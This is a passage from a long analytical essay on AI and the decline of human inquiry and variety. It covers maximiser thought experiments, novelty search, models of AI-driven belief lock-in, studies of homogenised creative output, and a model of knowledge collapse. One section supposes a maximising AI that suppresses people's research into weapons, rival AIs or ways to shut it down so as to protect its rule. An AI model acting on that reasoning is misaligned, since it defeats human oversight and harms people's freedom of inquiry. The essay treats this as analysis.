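Much of this disagreement disappears once research that serves the goal is separated from variety in the lives of people or other conscious beings. In his own essay, Yudkowsky describes aliens who spend their whole history playing the most exciting level of the most exciting video game ever found, while AIs without consciousness do the drudgery of searching for a better one. That civilisation has a research programme but, from a human point of view, hardly any variety in its lives.

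Tyler has the better argument about research as long as there are useful things left to learn. A maximiser needs to understand brains, energy and materials, and once it has made a discovery it can use it everywhere. Yudkowsky is probably right that research would take a falling share of its resources, but a small share can still be a large amount. If a civilisation a million times as rich as today's spent one ten-thousandth of its income on research, its research budget would be a hundred times the world's present output.

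That research would be selective, though. Mathematics contains endless problems, and a maximiser has reason to solve only those that might help it. Tyler's argument also weakens as conditions become more stable. Rivals keep changing the problems an agent faces, so learning stays useful, but a system without rivals, in surroundings it already understood, could run out of useful research sooner.

Yudkowsky is more persuasive on the variety of lives. Tyler's argument doesn't require the beneficiaries of research to experience anything new. For example, a drug laboratory may test a thousand compounds and then sell everybody the same pill. An agent is also most tempted to repeat itself when it is nearly perfect, because far more strategies are good enough to use than are best.

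### Whether pleasure itself needs variety

A system that maximises paperclips could make identical ones forever, but pleasures fade with repetition. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the extra appeal of a warm chatbot fell by more than half over twenty sessions. *In search of boredom* (Danckert and Elpidorou, 2023) describes boredom as a signal that a person has left a "Goldilocks" zone, in which a task engages the mind neither too little nor too much. If that is right, a system designed to please ordinary people would have to keep offering them something new, and some of them would enjoy real research.

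This protection lasts only as long as the system doesn't alter people's minds. *Against Against Boredom* responds to the suggestion that a sufficiently advanced society might edit boredom out of its members' lives. A strict maximiser could easily choose that edit, because it might be needed only once, while supplying each person with novelty would use resources indefinitely. If the system built happiness machines, it could design them without boredom from the start.

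A system that maximises pleasure could replace discovery with the feeling of it, which takes fewer resources to produce. *Value is Fragile* describes a mind that keeps feeling as though it has made an important discovery or found the perfect lover, when it has done neither. Its experiences could seem as varied as anyone liked. A system that measured only how they felt would have no reason to provide real discoveries unless it needed the results.

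*Against Against Boredom* objects to removing boredom on moral grounds, and uses a toy theory to explain why. In this theory, an agent acts to keep as many future states as possible within its reach. That aim would give it a reason to avoid settling into one repeated experience. The aim of maximising pleasure gives no such reason once repetition no longer reduces pleasure.

### How a fixed objective can hide the way to itself

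So far the planner has known its options and been unsure only of their worth. In much real research nobody has a list of the options, and the steps that lead to a great improvement may look useless at the time. Michael Faraday's experiments with magnets and coils in 1831 probably gave few people any immediate pleasure, but every electrically powered concert since has depended on them. A system that judged each project by its immediate effect on pleasure could miss the largest gains in pleasure.

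Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, studied this problem with evolutionary algorithms, programs that search for better solutions by copying and altering the most successful ones. These programs normally score each candidate by how close it comes to a goal. Lehman and Stanley call a problem *deceptive* when pursuing higher scores is unlikely to reach the goal in a reasonable time. They compare it to a Chinese finger trap, in which a person must first push their fingers together to free them, because the obvious approach of pulling them apart tightens the trap.

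Their alternative, *novelty search*, ignores closeness to the goal and rewards behaviour that differs from anything seen before. The program runs each candidate and records what it does, for example where a robot comes to rest. It then measures how far that behaviour is from the *k* most similar ones, taken from the current population and from an archive of earlier discoveries. The novelty score of a behaviour *x* is the average of those distances:

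ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here μ₁ to μₖ are the nearest earlier behaviours. If *k* is 3, a robot that stops 2, 3 and 4 steps from its nearest neighbours scores 3, and one that stops 20, 22 and 24 steps away scores 22, even if it has moved away from the exit. The program breeds from the highest scorers and adds a behaviour to the archive if its score passes a threshold, so repeating an earlier behaviour tends to score low.

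Novelty search is more orderly than random wandering. Lehman and Stanley combined it with NEAT, which starts with small neural networks and gradually adds to them, so simple behaviours tend to come first. A two-legged robot starts by falling over. Once it has fallen in every easy way, it can score well for novelty only by staying up longer, and it may eventually walk even though nobody rewarded walking.

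In the main test, a small neural network steered a simulated robot through a maze, using sensors that detected obstacles and the direction of the exit. The conventional version of the program rewarded robots for finishing near the exit, but some dead ends ran close to it, so robots that entered them scored well and their descendants stayed there. Novelty search solved the easier of two mazes in about a third as many trials as the conventional version. On the harder maze, where a robot had to move well away from the exit before it could reach it, novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs and the conventional version in 3.

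These results don't show that having a goal is harmful in general. The maze had walls that limited what a robot could do, and Lehman and Stanley say their method suits problems with such limits. People also chose which behaviour to record, and the program checked each robot against the goal to determine when to stop. Removing the goal doesn't guarantee endless invention either. Lehman and Stanley describe Tierra, a simulated world in which self-copying programs competed for a computer's resources. It produced parasites and then hosts with immunity to them, but, as in similar worlds, novelty was hard to sustain.

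More recent systems tend to pursue a goal while preserving variety. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a programming agent that rewrites its own code. It stores earlier versions of itself in an archive and chooses which to develop next, favouring those with high test scores and those with few descendants. Its success rate on SWE-bench, a test of real software problems, rose from 20 to 50 per cent. A variant without the archive, which always built on its latest self, improved much less. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, also from 2025, similarly keeps a varied store of programs while it searches for better algorithms.

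Both systems pursue fixed scores, so they support Tyler's claim that exploration is a tool for almost any goal. A pleasure maximiser that understood deception could devote resources to research with no visible connection to pleasure. One that didn't understand it might settle for a mediocre kind of bliss and stop exploring too early, even by its own standard.

### When it would stop other people's inquiry

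A system could go on exploring while preventing everyone else from doing so. Whether it did so would depend on what their inquiry contributed, what resources it used, and whether it threatened the system's control.

People's discoveries might be useful to a system that maximises pleasure. If it cannot predict which line of research will succeed, it has reason to let many people follow their own hunches, for much the same reason that the Darwin Gödel Machine keeps its archive. This reason would weaken if machines became better than people at every kind of research. But inquiry that contributes nothing can still be harmless, and people who enjoy it add to the total pleasure. The system would have no reason to stop a retired teacher who enjoys geometry from working on it with a pencil.

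A system that maximises pleasure is less likely to continue research that uses many resources. Suppose a laboratory uses resources that could otherwise keep 1,000 people blissfully happy for a year. If its work has a one per cent chance of raising the pleasure of a billion people by 0.01 per cent for a year, the expected gain equals the pleasure given up. If the improvement would last longer, the system would have reason to keep the laboratory open. But if machines could do the same work with half the resources, the system would close the laboratory and use them instead.

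Closing a laboratory to save money is different from banning its questions, because people can still pursue them elsewhere. With a strict enough maximiser, that difference could become small. Every building, watt and hour has some alternative use, so a system that tried to turn everything it could reach into pleasure would repurpose even a retired teacher's house. A system with a limited task or control of limited resources would leave much more alone.

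The system would have a much stronger reason to interfere with research that threatened its control, such as work that could produce a weapon, a rival AI or a way to shut it down. Patience has the opposite effect here from the one it had in the town. A system that discounted future pleasure by a tenth each year would value its whole future at ten years of present pleasure, so a project with a one-in-a-million risk of ending its rule would mean an expected loss of about five minutes' worth. For a system that expected to rule for ten billion years and did not discount at all, the expected loss would be 10,000 years' worth. The second system would therefore be far less willing to let others explore dangerous subjects, even though it would be more willing to explore for itself.

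This reasoning applies to many goals besides pleasure. A system that maximised paperclips, or the amount of music in the universe, would also achieve less of its goal if it were overthrown. Even one that maximised scientific knowledge might suppress a laboratory that threatened to replace it. A pleasure maximiser has an additional reason to suppress research, because some findings distress people, but it could often avoid that distress more easily by hiding the findings than by preventing the research.

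Mond's policy in *Brave New World* fits this account, since he restricts science where it could threaten stability but tolerates it among exiles on islands.

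## How shared AI advice can narrow beliefs and ideas

Discovery could also decline without anyone suppressing it, if people who rely on the same AI advice come to hold the same beliefs and have the same ideas. Neighbours, librarians and doctors make different mistakes when they give advice, but a single chatbot may give a million people the same wrong answer. Researchers use the term *homogenisation* for a fall in the variety of ideas, beliefs or works across a group, which can happen even while each person's work improves. Theoretical research on it mostly concerns beliefs, while experiments mostly concern ideas and writing.

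### A loop that counts evidence twice

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her town's river will flood. The chatbot's developers later train a new version on conversations like hers. When she asks about floods again, the chatbot agrees with her, and she takes this as independent confirmation, although part of the answer came from her. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) modeled this feedback loop mathematically and asked when it would lock a whole population into a false belief.

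In the model, N − 1 people and one AI adviser estimate an unknown quantity, such as the depth of a lake. At every step, each person takes a new measurement, which is right on average but contains random error. Each person keeps a private estimate based only on their own measurements, and an overall estimate that also uses the AI's latest report. The AI sees only the overall estimates, combines them, and reports the result to everyone.

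Each estimate has a *precision*, a number for how certain it is, and more precise estimates count for more. Trust determines how much precision a listener accepts. Someone with a trust of 1 takes a report at face value, and someone with a trust of 0.3 treats it as having 30 per cent of the precision it claims. The AI's trust in each person is λ₁, and each person's trust in the AI is λ₂. The *trust matrix*, W, records who trusts whom. With one AI and three people it looks like this:

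| Listener | AI | Ana | Ben | Cai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0 | λ₁ | λ₁ | λ₁ |
| Ana | λ₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | λ₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cai | λ₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros between people mean that they never talk to one another. If p is the precision people get from their own measurements and q is their overall precision, the rule for updating is

q(t+1) = p(t+1) + W q(t)

The double counting happens because Ana adds the AI's precision to her own as if all its evidence were new to her, and the AI does the same with hers.

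Evidence that reaches the AI goes out to N − 1 people, who each accept a fraction λ₂ of it. The AI then accepts a fraction λ₁ of what each person passes back, so a round trip multiplies the weight of the evidence by (N−1)λ₁λ₂. Qiu and colleagues prove that everyone's belief converges on the truth if this product is 1 or less, but that the probability of reaching the truth is zero if it is more than 1.

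With ten users and one model, N is 11. If trust is 0.30 each way, 10 × 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.90, so each echo of a measurement is 0.90 times as strong as the last. Together they add up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, which means the AI ends up counting every measurement ten times. This makes everybody too confident, but it inflates early and late measurements equally, so the average still settles on the truth.

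With a trust of 0.33 each way, each echo is about 1.09 times as strong as the last, so a measurement eventually carries about 5,000 times the weight of one taken a hundred round trips later. People keep measuring the lake, but the new measurements hardly matter, and the group becomes certain of whatever the first few happened to suggest.

With 100 users, a trust of just over 0.1 each way is enough to meet the condition. The condition becomes easier to meet as the group grows if trust stays the same, but Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each voice less weight in a larger group. If the AI gave each of its N − 1 users a trust of 1/(N−1), the product would equal λ₂ for any number of users. Lock-in would then require people to treat the AI's reports as more precise than stated. For a chatbot with a billion users, the prediction depends almost entirely on how trust changes with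 the number of users.

The model also assumes that nobody corrects for double counting. Ana could give the chatbot's agreement less weight because it learned from people like her. AI systems could make a similar correction. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) trained models to give less weight to reports that repeat earlier ones, then put them in a simulated loop where people relayed the AI's reports without adding evidence. Average errors fell by 65 to 77 per cent in one family of models and by 79 to 91 per cent in another.

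Real people may also change their beliefs less readily than the model's agents, which update at every step. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) reanalysed data on people who repeatedly received feedback from an AI, and found that many of their stated beliefs did not change, while a smaller number changed a lot. Finally, the model leaves out fact-checking and anything the AI learns from sources other than its users. Qiu and colleagues accept that both work against lock-in, but say the strength of these effects is an open problem.

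### What the simulation and the chat records add

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. GPT-4.1-Nano, a small language model, played 100 people and the authority they consulted. The simulated people started with opinions on a topic from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit debate forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, the authority read everyone's opinion and broadcast a summary, and the people revised their views according to how much they had been told to trust it.

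A stronger model scored each opinion from 0 to 1. One topic was whether the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg had betrayed her ideals by not retiring earlier. Opinions on it began in two camps with an average near 0.5, but after 200 rounds almost everyone scored close to 0.9. All four topics ended near one extreme or the other, and the result held across eight runs.

The simulation shows that the loop can work through language as well as numbers, but it is poor evidence about people because all 100 participants were copies of one model, received no new evidence and were told to defer. Groups made up only of AI systems may be unusually likely to converge. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment in which networks of AI systems lost variety as they revised one another's stories, while networks that mixed people and AI kept a better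 balance between creativity and variety.

The team looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had over a year with a site offering free access to ChatGPT's models. They used a language model to extract the concepts in each conversation and arranged 5.4 million of them in a tree, with specific concepts as leaves and broader groups as branches. Their main measure, *lineage diversity*, is based on the size of the smallest branch that contains both concepts in a randomly chosen pair. The score is 1 if the concepts are unrelated and 0 if they are identical. The scale is logarithmic, so in a tree of a million concepts, pairs that typically shared a branch of 1,000 would score 0.5. The main analysis covered the 2.5 per cent of concepts most closely tied to morality, politics or religion.

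Over the year, the variety of these concepts fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5-turbo, a cheaper model. Across all concepts, variety fell for both. The team then looked for sudden bends in the trend on the three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model, reasoning that each new version had learned from more recent human data. The main measure turned downwards at all three, but for the last GPT-3.5-turbo update, only two of the six measures fell significantly and one rose slightly.

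A further analysis covered the most active 1 per cent of users and controlled for who they were, their language and how long they had used the site. All six measures fell after updates, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. Those two measures fell by about 0.1 per update on a rescaled score, apparently a tenth of a standard deviation. Among less active users, variety tended to rise with use, perhaps because people who found the chatbot unhelpful had left and the rest kept discovering new uses for it.

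The drops have several possible explanations besides the loop. Users may have moved some kinds of work from one model to another, or something else may have changed around the same time, and Qiu and colleagues say they are not certain why the drops occurred. They could not see what data had gone into each new version, so they only assume that users' beliefs feed back into the model. The measure also tracks what people type, which may differ from what they believe. A student who uses a chatbot all term for one ethics course will ask it about a narrow range of moral topics, even if she hasn't changed her mind about any of them.

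### Why speed and a single adviser can make learning worse

Shared advice can also mislead people by counting some groups' evidence too heavily. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies this with the DeGroot model, a standard account of social learning. Each person gets only one piece of evidence, at the start. People then repeatedly replace their belief with a weighted average of the beliefs of those they listen to, until everyone agrees. The *learning gap* is the distance between this consensus and the plain average of everyone's evidence, which is the best estimate the group could have made.

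Suppose 200 hill farmers and 100 fishermen want to predict the height of the next flood. The farmers' evidence averages 4 metres and the fishermen's 1 metre, so the best estimate is 3 metres. People are five times as likely to be linked to someone in their own group as to someone in the other. The farmers mostly hear each other, while the fishermen also hear a lot from the larger group, so the consensus without AI is 3.28 metres.

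Now add an AI that gathers beliefs from both groups and broadcasts a single figure. Each new figure is ρ times the old one plus (1 − ρ) times the current average belief, so a ρ close to 1 means slow updating. Let its training weights be fair, with two-thirds on the farmers and one-third on the fishermen. The formula that Acemoglu and colleagues derive then gives these results:

| Situation | Consensus |
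|---|---|
| No AI | 3.28 m |
| Very slow updating | 3.00 m |
| Very fast updating; everyone gives the AI 20% of the weight | 3.17 m |
| Very fast updating; farmers give it 5%, fishermen 50% | 3.35 m |

The slow AI keeps the fairly weighted evidence it started with and gradually draws everyone towards it. The fast AI follows current beliefs, which the farmers already dominate, and feeds them back. The fast AI still helps when both groups rely on it equally. But when the fishermen rely on it heavily and the farmers hardly do, the fishermen replace their own evidence with a summary that mostly reflects the farmers' evidence, and the consensus is worse than it would be without AI.

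A developer seldom knows how divided a society is or who will rely on its product. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore ask whether any choice of training weights would reduce the learning gap across a whole range of such conditions. They prove that some choices do if the AI updates more slowly than a threshold speed, but essentially none do if it updates faster. Slow updating does not correct for skewed data, however. If the AI in the example put 90 per cent of its weight on the farmers, very slow updating would give 3.70 metres. Deliberately favouring the minority can also make learning worse. When the two groups rely on the AI equally and only lightly, favouring the minority improves learning only at moderate levels of division.

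Local advisers do better than a global one in the model. Suppose the farmers know about soil and the fishermen know about the sea. One AI learns about soil only from the farmers, who rely on it more than the fishermen do, and another learns about the sea only from the fishermen, who rely on it more than the farmers do. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that these local AIs improve learning on both subjects, however fast they update. Replacing them with a single global AI makes learning worse on at least one subject, because giving the farmers more weight on soil also gives them more weight on the sea.

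That last result depends on the global AI using the same weights for every subject. A real language model might learn to rely on cardiologists for questions about hearts and on plumbers for questions about pipes, which would give it some of the advantages of local advisers. The result also depends on each local AI learning from people who know the subject. A local AI trained on a community with a shared misconception would repeat it. The case for several advisers is therefore strongest where each has evidence the others lack.

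Training AI models on text that earlier models generated can cause a related problem called *model collapse*, in which the models' quality declines. Suppose one text in a hundred contains a rare dialect word, and a model writes 100 new texts, each with the same 1 per cent chance of containing it. The chance that none of them contains the word is 37 per cent, and in that case a successor trained only on those texts would never learn it. Keeping the original texts in the training data prevents this, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues argued in 2024 that developers can avoid collapse by keeping human data and adding generated data to it. Acemoglu and colleagues see their fast AI as a social version of the same failure, in which the amount of data stays large but less and less of it is independent.

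### Whether different models give the same answers

Competition between chatbot makers would protect variety if their chatbots disagreed. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots disagree, using 100 open-ended requests from real conversations. They studied more than 70 models and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They compared the answers using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that software assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A similarity of 1 means the lists match completely.

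In 79 per cent of model-request pairs, the model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as alike, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, most compared it to a river.

These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how alike people's answers would be. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) points out that the only comparison was with answers to unrelated requests, which have a similarity of about 0.1 because they share no topic. Jiang and colleagues' paper now describes that figure as a guide to the scale, not a matched baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers to the same request that expressed different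 ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Even these pairs typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent of them scored above 0.8.

Part of the effect remained under this stricter comparison. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. In Schaeffer and colleagues' sample of newer models, 80.5 per cent of the metaphors about time included a river. But people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so the models may be reproducing a human habit.

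Other studies compare AI with people. Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett gave the same verbal creativity tests to 22 chatbots and 102 people, as described in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026). Individual chatbots did about as well as the average person or slightly better, but their answers were much more alike than the people's. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) found the same for product ideas across four studies, although these used GPT-3 and GPT-4, which are now outdated. Today's models probably give a narrower range of answers than a similar number of people would, though the similarity scores in *Artificial Hivemind* exaggerate the difference.

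### What happens when people use the models

Narrow answers from AI don't necessarily lead to narrow work by people, who can ignore, combine or rewrite them. Doshi and Hauser (2024) drew attention to the problem with an early experiment, reported in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*. They asked people to write eight-sentence stories, some alone and some with up to five story ideas from an AI. Readers found the stories written with AI ideas more creative and enjoyable, but those stories were more alike. Doshi and Hauser compared this to a social dilemma, because each writer gains from using the AI while the group produces a narrower range of stories.

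Later studies mostly support this finding. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) pooled six results covering 1,017 people and estimated that AI assistance reduced variety by 0.86 standard deviations, a large effect with a wide margin of error. A larger review by Alwin de Rooij and Michael Mose Biskjaer, reported by Dolan, combined 61 results from 19 studies and also found that AI made people's work more alike. The effect was strongest when people were solving a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport. It was small in comparisons of real essays and artworks from before and after AI tools became common.

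Whether the AI supplies the idea or polishes it makes a large difference. Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, asked native and non-native speakers of English to write metaphors. Some worked alone, some received AI suggestions for the metaphor itself, and some thought of their own metaphor before an AI helped them explain it. The table shows how closely each metaphor resembled the average of the others in its group, so higher numbers mean less variety:

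| Writers | No AI | AI supplies ideas | AI refines people's own ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 0.421 | 0.457 | 0.426 |
| Non-native speakers | 0.398 | 0.451 | 0.409 |

AI-supplied ideas reduced variety in both groups, and the extra variety that non-native speakers had contributed was no longer detectable. When the AI only refined people's ideas, variety hardly changed. But when Dong and Yakura measured the explanations along with the metaphors, the refined texts were also more alike. The AI had made people's wording more uniform but left their ideas varied, so a study that measured only finished texts could have mistaken uniform wording for a loss of variety in ideas.

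Some experiments find no loss of variety, or even a gain. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024), people who saw AI-generated ideas among other examples were no more creative individually, but their ideas were more varied as a group. In *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024), Kumar, Jordan and colleagues asked 460 people to think of unusual uses for everyday objects such as a tyre. Those who saw seven AI ideas for each object came up with as wide a range of ideas as people who worked alone, apparently because many preferred to think of their own.

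The results probably differ because variety falls as people adopt more from the AI. Seeing an AI's suggestion can start a new line of thought, but if many people use it as the plot of a story, their stories become more alike. This would also explain why polishing does little harm to ideas. If so, laboratory results may not predict what happens as people get used to AI, since they could become either more selective or more reliant. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026) found, discouragingly, that participants with more experience of AI relied more on its suggestions and wrote more similar texts.

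### Ways to keep variety

Jo and Raghavan mainly wanted to test whether rewards could restore variety. They had 200 people write short stories and 400 write a sales pitch for a camera, with or without a chatbot. Half competed for originality bonuses, and the rest earned bonuses for good technique. Among chatbot users, those who competed on originality wrote more varied texts than those rewarded for technique, though the difference was statistically significant only in the larger experiment. Those who competed on originality kept using the chatbot but copied less of its text. Their work was still less varied than that of people writing alone, and its technical quality was slightly lower.

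The rewards in that experiment are more like those of a novelist or an advertiser than those of an office worker writing a routine report. Where people aren't rewarded for being different, variety may depend on how developers design the tools.

Changing the request is the easiest remedy. Schaeffer and colleagues added instructions such as to write as a poet known for startling images, or to avoid the metaphor most models would choose. Among answers they could classify, the share expressing the most common idea fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent. The embeddings also spread out a great deal, but the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a rise that could have been due to chance. Much of the extra variety may therefore have been in wording.

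Another option is to give people several AI advisers with different characters. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) created ten AI personas with different creative outlooks. Plots from any one persona were alike, but the ten together varied enough to keep the writers' stories diverse as a group. Personas work less well as substitutes for people. Dong and Yakura gave models each writer's age, education, first language and other details, but even the best model's metaphors had only about 75 per cent of the variety of those that people wrote without AI.

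Technical changes to how a model chooses its words have had mixed results. Jiang and colleagues tried a method meant to increase variety, but 61 per cent of pairs of answers still had a similarity above 0.8. When Dong and Yakura raised one model's randomness enough to make its metaphors more varied, about one word in seven was gibberish. *Seeing the Hivemind* (2026) reports better results from steering a model away from phrases its answers share. This increased variety in meaning by 85 to 167 per cent. The 16 people who tried it found the results more useful and coherent, but that is too small a group to show how it would work in general use.

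Using models from several companies may help less than it seems, because their answers are so alike. The competing AI systems that Outlook India proposes would therefore need different training data or aims, as well as different owners. This fits the theory of Acemoglu and colleagues, in which local advisers help because they learn from different people.

### Narrower output and narrower minds

These falls in variety would not last if people thought as freely as before once they stopped using AI. Students who use the same calculator write down the same answers, but that doesn't mean their minds have become alike. Evidence that AI has narrowed people's thinking has to come from what they do without it after they have used it.

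Kumar and colleagues asked people to think of uses for a new object without help, about a minute after any AI use had ended. Some had earlier seen ideas from the AI, some had received general strategies from it, such as combining the object with something else, and some had worked alone throughout. The people who had seen ideas did about as well as those who had worked alone. Those who had received strategies produced ideas that were less original and more alike than those of people who had worked alone. Because people can apply a habit of thought to any object, but can rarely reuse a suggestion for a tyre on a shoe, AI tutors and coaches might narrow thinking more than tools that simply give answers.

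This narrowing could persist after people stop using AI. *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024) followed people who had used ChatGPT for creative tasks and found that their gain in creativity disappeared once they worked without it. A month later, their ideas were still more alike than those of people who had never used it. De Rooij and Biskjaer's review also found signs that the effect persists, but they call that evidence preliminary because so few studies have tested it.

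A month is short compared with the generations that a lasting loss of variety would take, and creative exercises reveal little about moral or political beliefs. AI could also weaken people's incentives to learn, or draw scientists towards the same topics, without reducing their abilities. Longer studies will be hard to run because they need people whom AI has not already influenced. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect metaphors from people online for comparison, but discarded the results because they suspected that most came from language models. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) raises the same difficulty for research on human behaviour in general, and questions whether a comparison group unaffected by AI still exists.

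## How good AI advice can weaken people's reasons to learn

AI advice could reduce discovery even if it were always accurate and tailored to each person. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) argue in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* that people who receive good personal advice have less reason to learn, and that a society can lose its shared knowledge if enough of them stop learning. Their mathematical model can reach a steady state in which shared general knowledge has vanished, which they call *knowledge collapse*.

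### What people learn for themselves and for others

A decision in the model needs both general knowledge, such as how infections work, and context-specific knowledge, such as what is wrong with a particular patient. In the model, facts about the patient are worth nothing to someone who knows no medicine, although medical knowledge may be of some use on its own.

The effort people put into solving their own problems also produces general knowledge. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug, for example, repairs her own system and learns something about the software that others could use. She gets the full benefit of the repair, but nearly all the benefit of the general lesson goes to other people, so she ignores it when she decides how hard to work. So even without AI, people learn less than would be best for everyone. An AI agent that finds the bug for her makes this worse, because she gets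 her repair and nobody learns the lesson.

The stock of general knowledge, X, measures how precisely a community can estimate something that keeps changing, as diseases and software do. From one cohort of decision-makers to the next it follows the rule

1/X(t+1) = 1/(X(t) + λ_G·I·e) + Σ²

where e is each person's effort, I is the number of people who pool what they learn, λ_G is the general knowledge that a unit of effort yields, and Σ² is how much the world changes in each period. If nobody makes an effort, 1/X grows by Σ² every period and X drifts towards zero.

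People choose their effort by weighing better decisions against a cost of e^α/α. Let P(X) be the chance that the general estimate is close enough to the truth, and P(Y) the same chance for the estimate of a person's own case. The precision of that second estimate is Y = σ⁻² + λ_I·e + τ, which adds together what the person knows without trying, what effort contributes, and the accuracy of the AI's advice, τ. The best level of effort satisfies

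Δ·P(X)·λ_I·P′(Y) = e^(α−1)

The left side is the gain from a little more effort, and the right side is the burden of that effort. Δ is the extra value of getting both estimates right. A larger shared stock raises the gain, but more accurate advice lowers it because someone who already has a good estimate gains less by improving it.

### The accuracy threshold

Whether knowledge can collapse depends on how sharply effort responds to its reward, an elasticity equal to 1/(α−1) in the model. If this elasticity is below 4, any positive stock of knowledge recovers to a single stable level, though more accurate AI lowers that level.

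If the elasticity is above 4, a community whose knowledge drops below a tipping point will see it fall to zero and stay there, because low knowledge discourages effort and low effort reduces knowledge further. A community that starts above the tipping point settles at a high level of knowledge. More accurate AI lowers that high level and raises the tipping point until the two meet. Beyond that accuracy, knowledge falls to zero regardless of how much the community had at the start.

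The following numbers are an illustration and describe no real field. Let Δ, λ_I and σ⁻² equal 1, with α = 1.1 and Σ² = 0.25, and let the community be so large (λ_G·I = 1.45 billion) that tiny individual efforts add up. Without AI the stock settles at 3.97, and 65 per cent of decisions succeed. The threshold is an accuracy of about 0.50. The table follows two such communities, one of which receives an AI with an accuracy of 0.4 and the other an AI with an accuracy of 0.6:

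| Periods since AI arrived | Stock (AI at 0.4) | Good decisions | Stock (AI at 0.6) | Good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.97 | 73% | 3.97 | 76% |
| 1 | 3.32 | 71% | 2.54 | 71% |
| 2 | 3.19 | 71% | 2.00 | 67% |
| 3 | 3.15 | 71% | 1.67 | 64% |
| 5 | 3.13 | 70% | 1.22 | 58% |
| 10 | 3.13 | 70% | 0.61 | 45% |

The more accurate AI looks better at first, but by the third period its users make worse decisions than people did without AI. This is because they no longer know enough to use its advice, even though the advice is as accurate as before.

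The other community is better off than before but less secure. Its tipping point has risen from 0.15 to 0.71, so a war or a long interruption to schooling that it would once have survived could now start a collapse.

The example assumes an elasticity of 10, at which a 10 per cent fall in the reward for effort cuts effort by 65 per cent. Even at an elasticity of 4 the cut would be 34 per cent. Most estimates of how working hours respond to pay are below 1. Learning may respond more strongly than paid work, but in the theory, a complete collapse happens only if the response is very strong.

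### Why the best AI might be less accurate than the best available

In the long run, the share of good decisions in the example rises from 65 per cent without AI to 69 per cent at an accuracy of 0.2, and peaks at just under 71 per cent at about 0.36. It drops back to 65 per cent just below the threshold and to zero beyond it. As advice improves, further improvements help less, while each further loss of general knowledge hurts more as that knowledge becomes scarce. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that welfare has a single peak of this kind under fairly mild conditions. This holds even where the elasticity is below 4, though welfare then declines gradually after the peak.

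They conclude that a regulator might deliberately add random error to the advice. If the stock were already too low, the regulator would first ban personal AI advice, so that people had to learn for themselves, and then allow it up to the best level of accuracy. In the example, a community that waited twenty periods would have a stock of 0.25. Capping accuracy at 0.36 would then be too late, because the tipping point at that accuracy is 0.59. A complete ban would bring the stock back above 0.59 within three periods, but it would also fail if the community waited a little more than thirty periods.

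*Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (MIT Stone Center, July 2026), a summary from the economists' own research centre, repeats this proposal. In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) consider it mostly infeasible because no company has a reason to make its own product worse, a country that acted alone would lose ground to its rivals, and accuracy is hard to define and harder to inspect across borders. They accept that individual professions could manage something similar, since several already restrict how their members give advice.

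The proposal also raises a moral problem. The model measures success by average welfare over an unlimited future, so the losses of people who live through the ban don't affect the result. A patient might reasonably object if their tumour went unnoticed because a regulator had blurred the scan report.

Better sharing of what people learn has no such drawback. In the model, a larger I always raises welfare and makes collapse harder, although the accuracy a community can tolerate grows only with the logarithm of I. At α = 1.1, a community ten times as large could eventually tolerate an extra 0.46 of accuracy. Fetzer, in *Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop*, argues that markets will not provide this sharing, because they pay for personal predictions and under-reward checking, replication and public reasoning. He wants universities, public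 agencies and civic bodies to maintain stores of knowledge that anyone can audit. Kallel and El Louadi favour similar institutions, partly because a country can build them without waiting for an international agreement.

### If AI adds knowledge of its own

The basic model assumes that AI discovers nothing general. In an extension, Acemoglu and colleagues let it add a fixed amount of general knowledge, τ_syn, in each period:

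1/X(t+1) = 1/(X(t) + λ_G·I·e + τ_syn) + Σ²

Zero is then no longer a steady state, because some knowledge arrives even if nobody makes an effort. If the AI with an accuracy of 0.6 added 1 unit per period in the example, the stock would settle at 1.9 and 66 per cent of decisions would succeed. If it added 5 units, the stock would settle at 2.8 and 72 per cent would succeed, a higher rate than any cap could achieve without AI discoveries. People also learn more in this version, because a larger shared stock makes their own learning more worthwhile.

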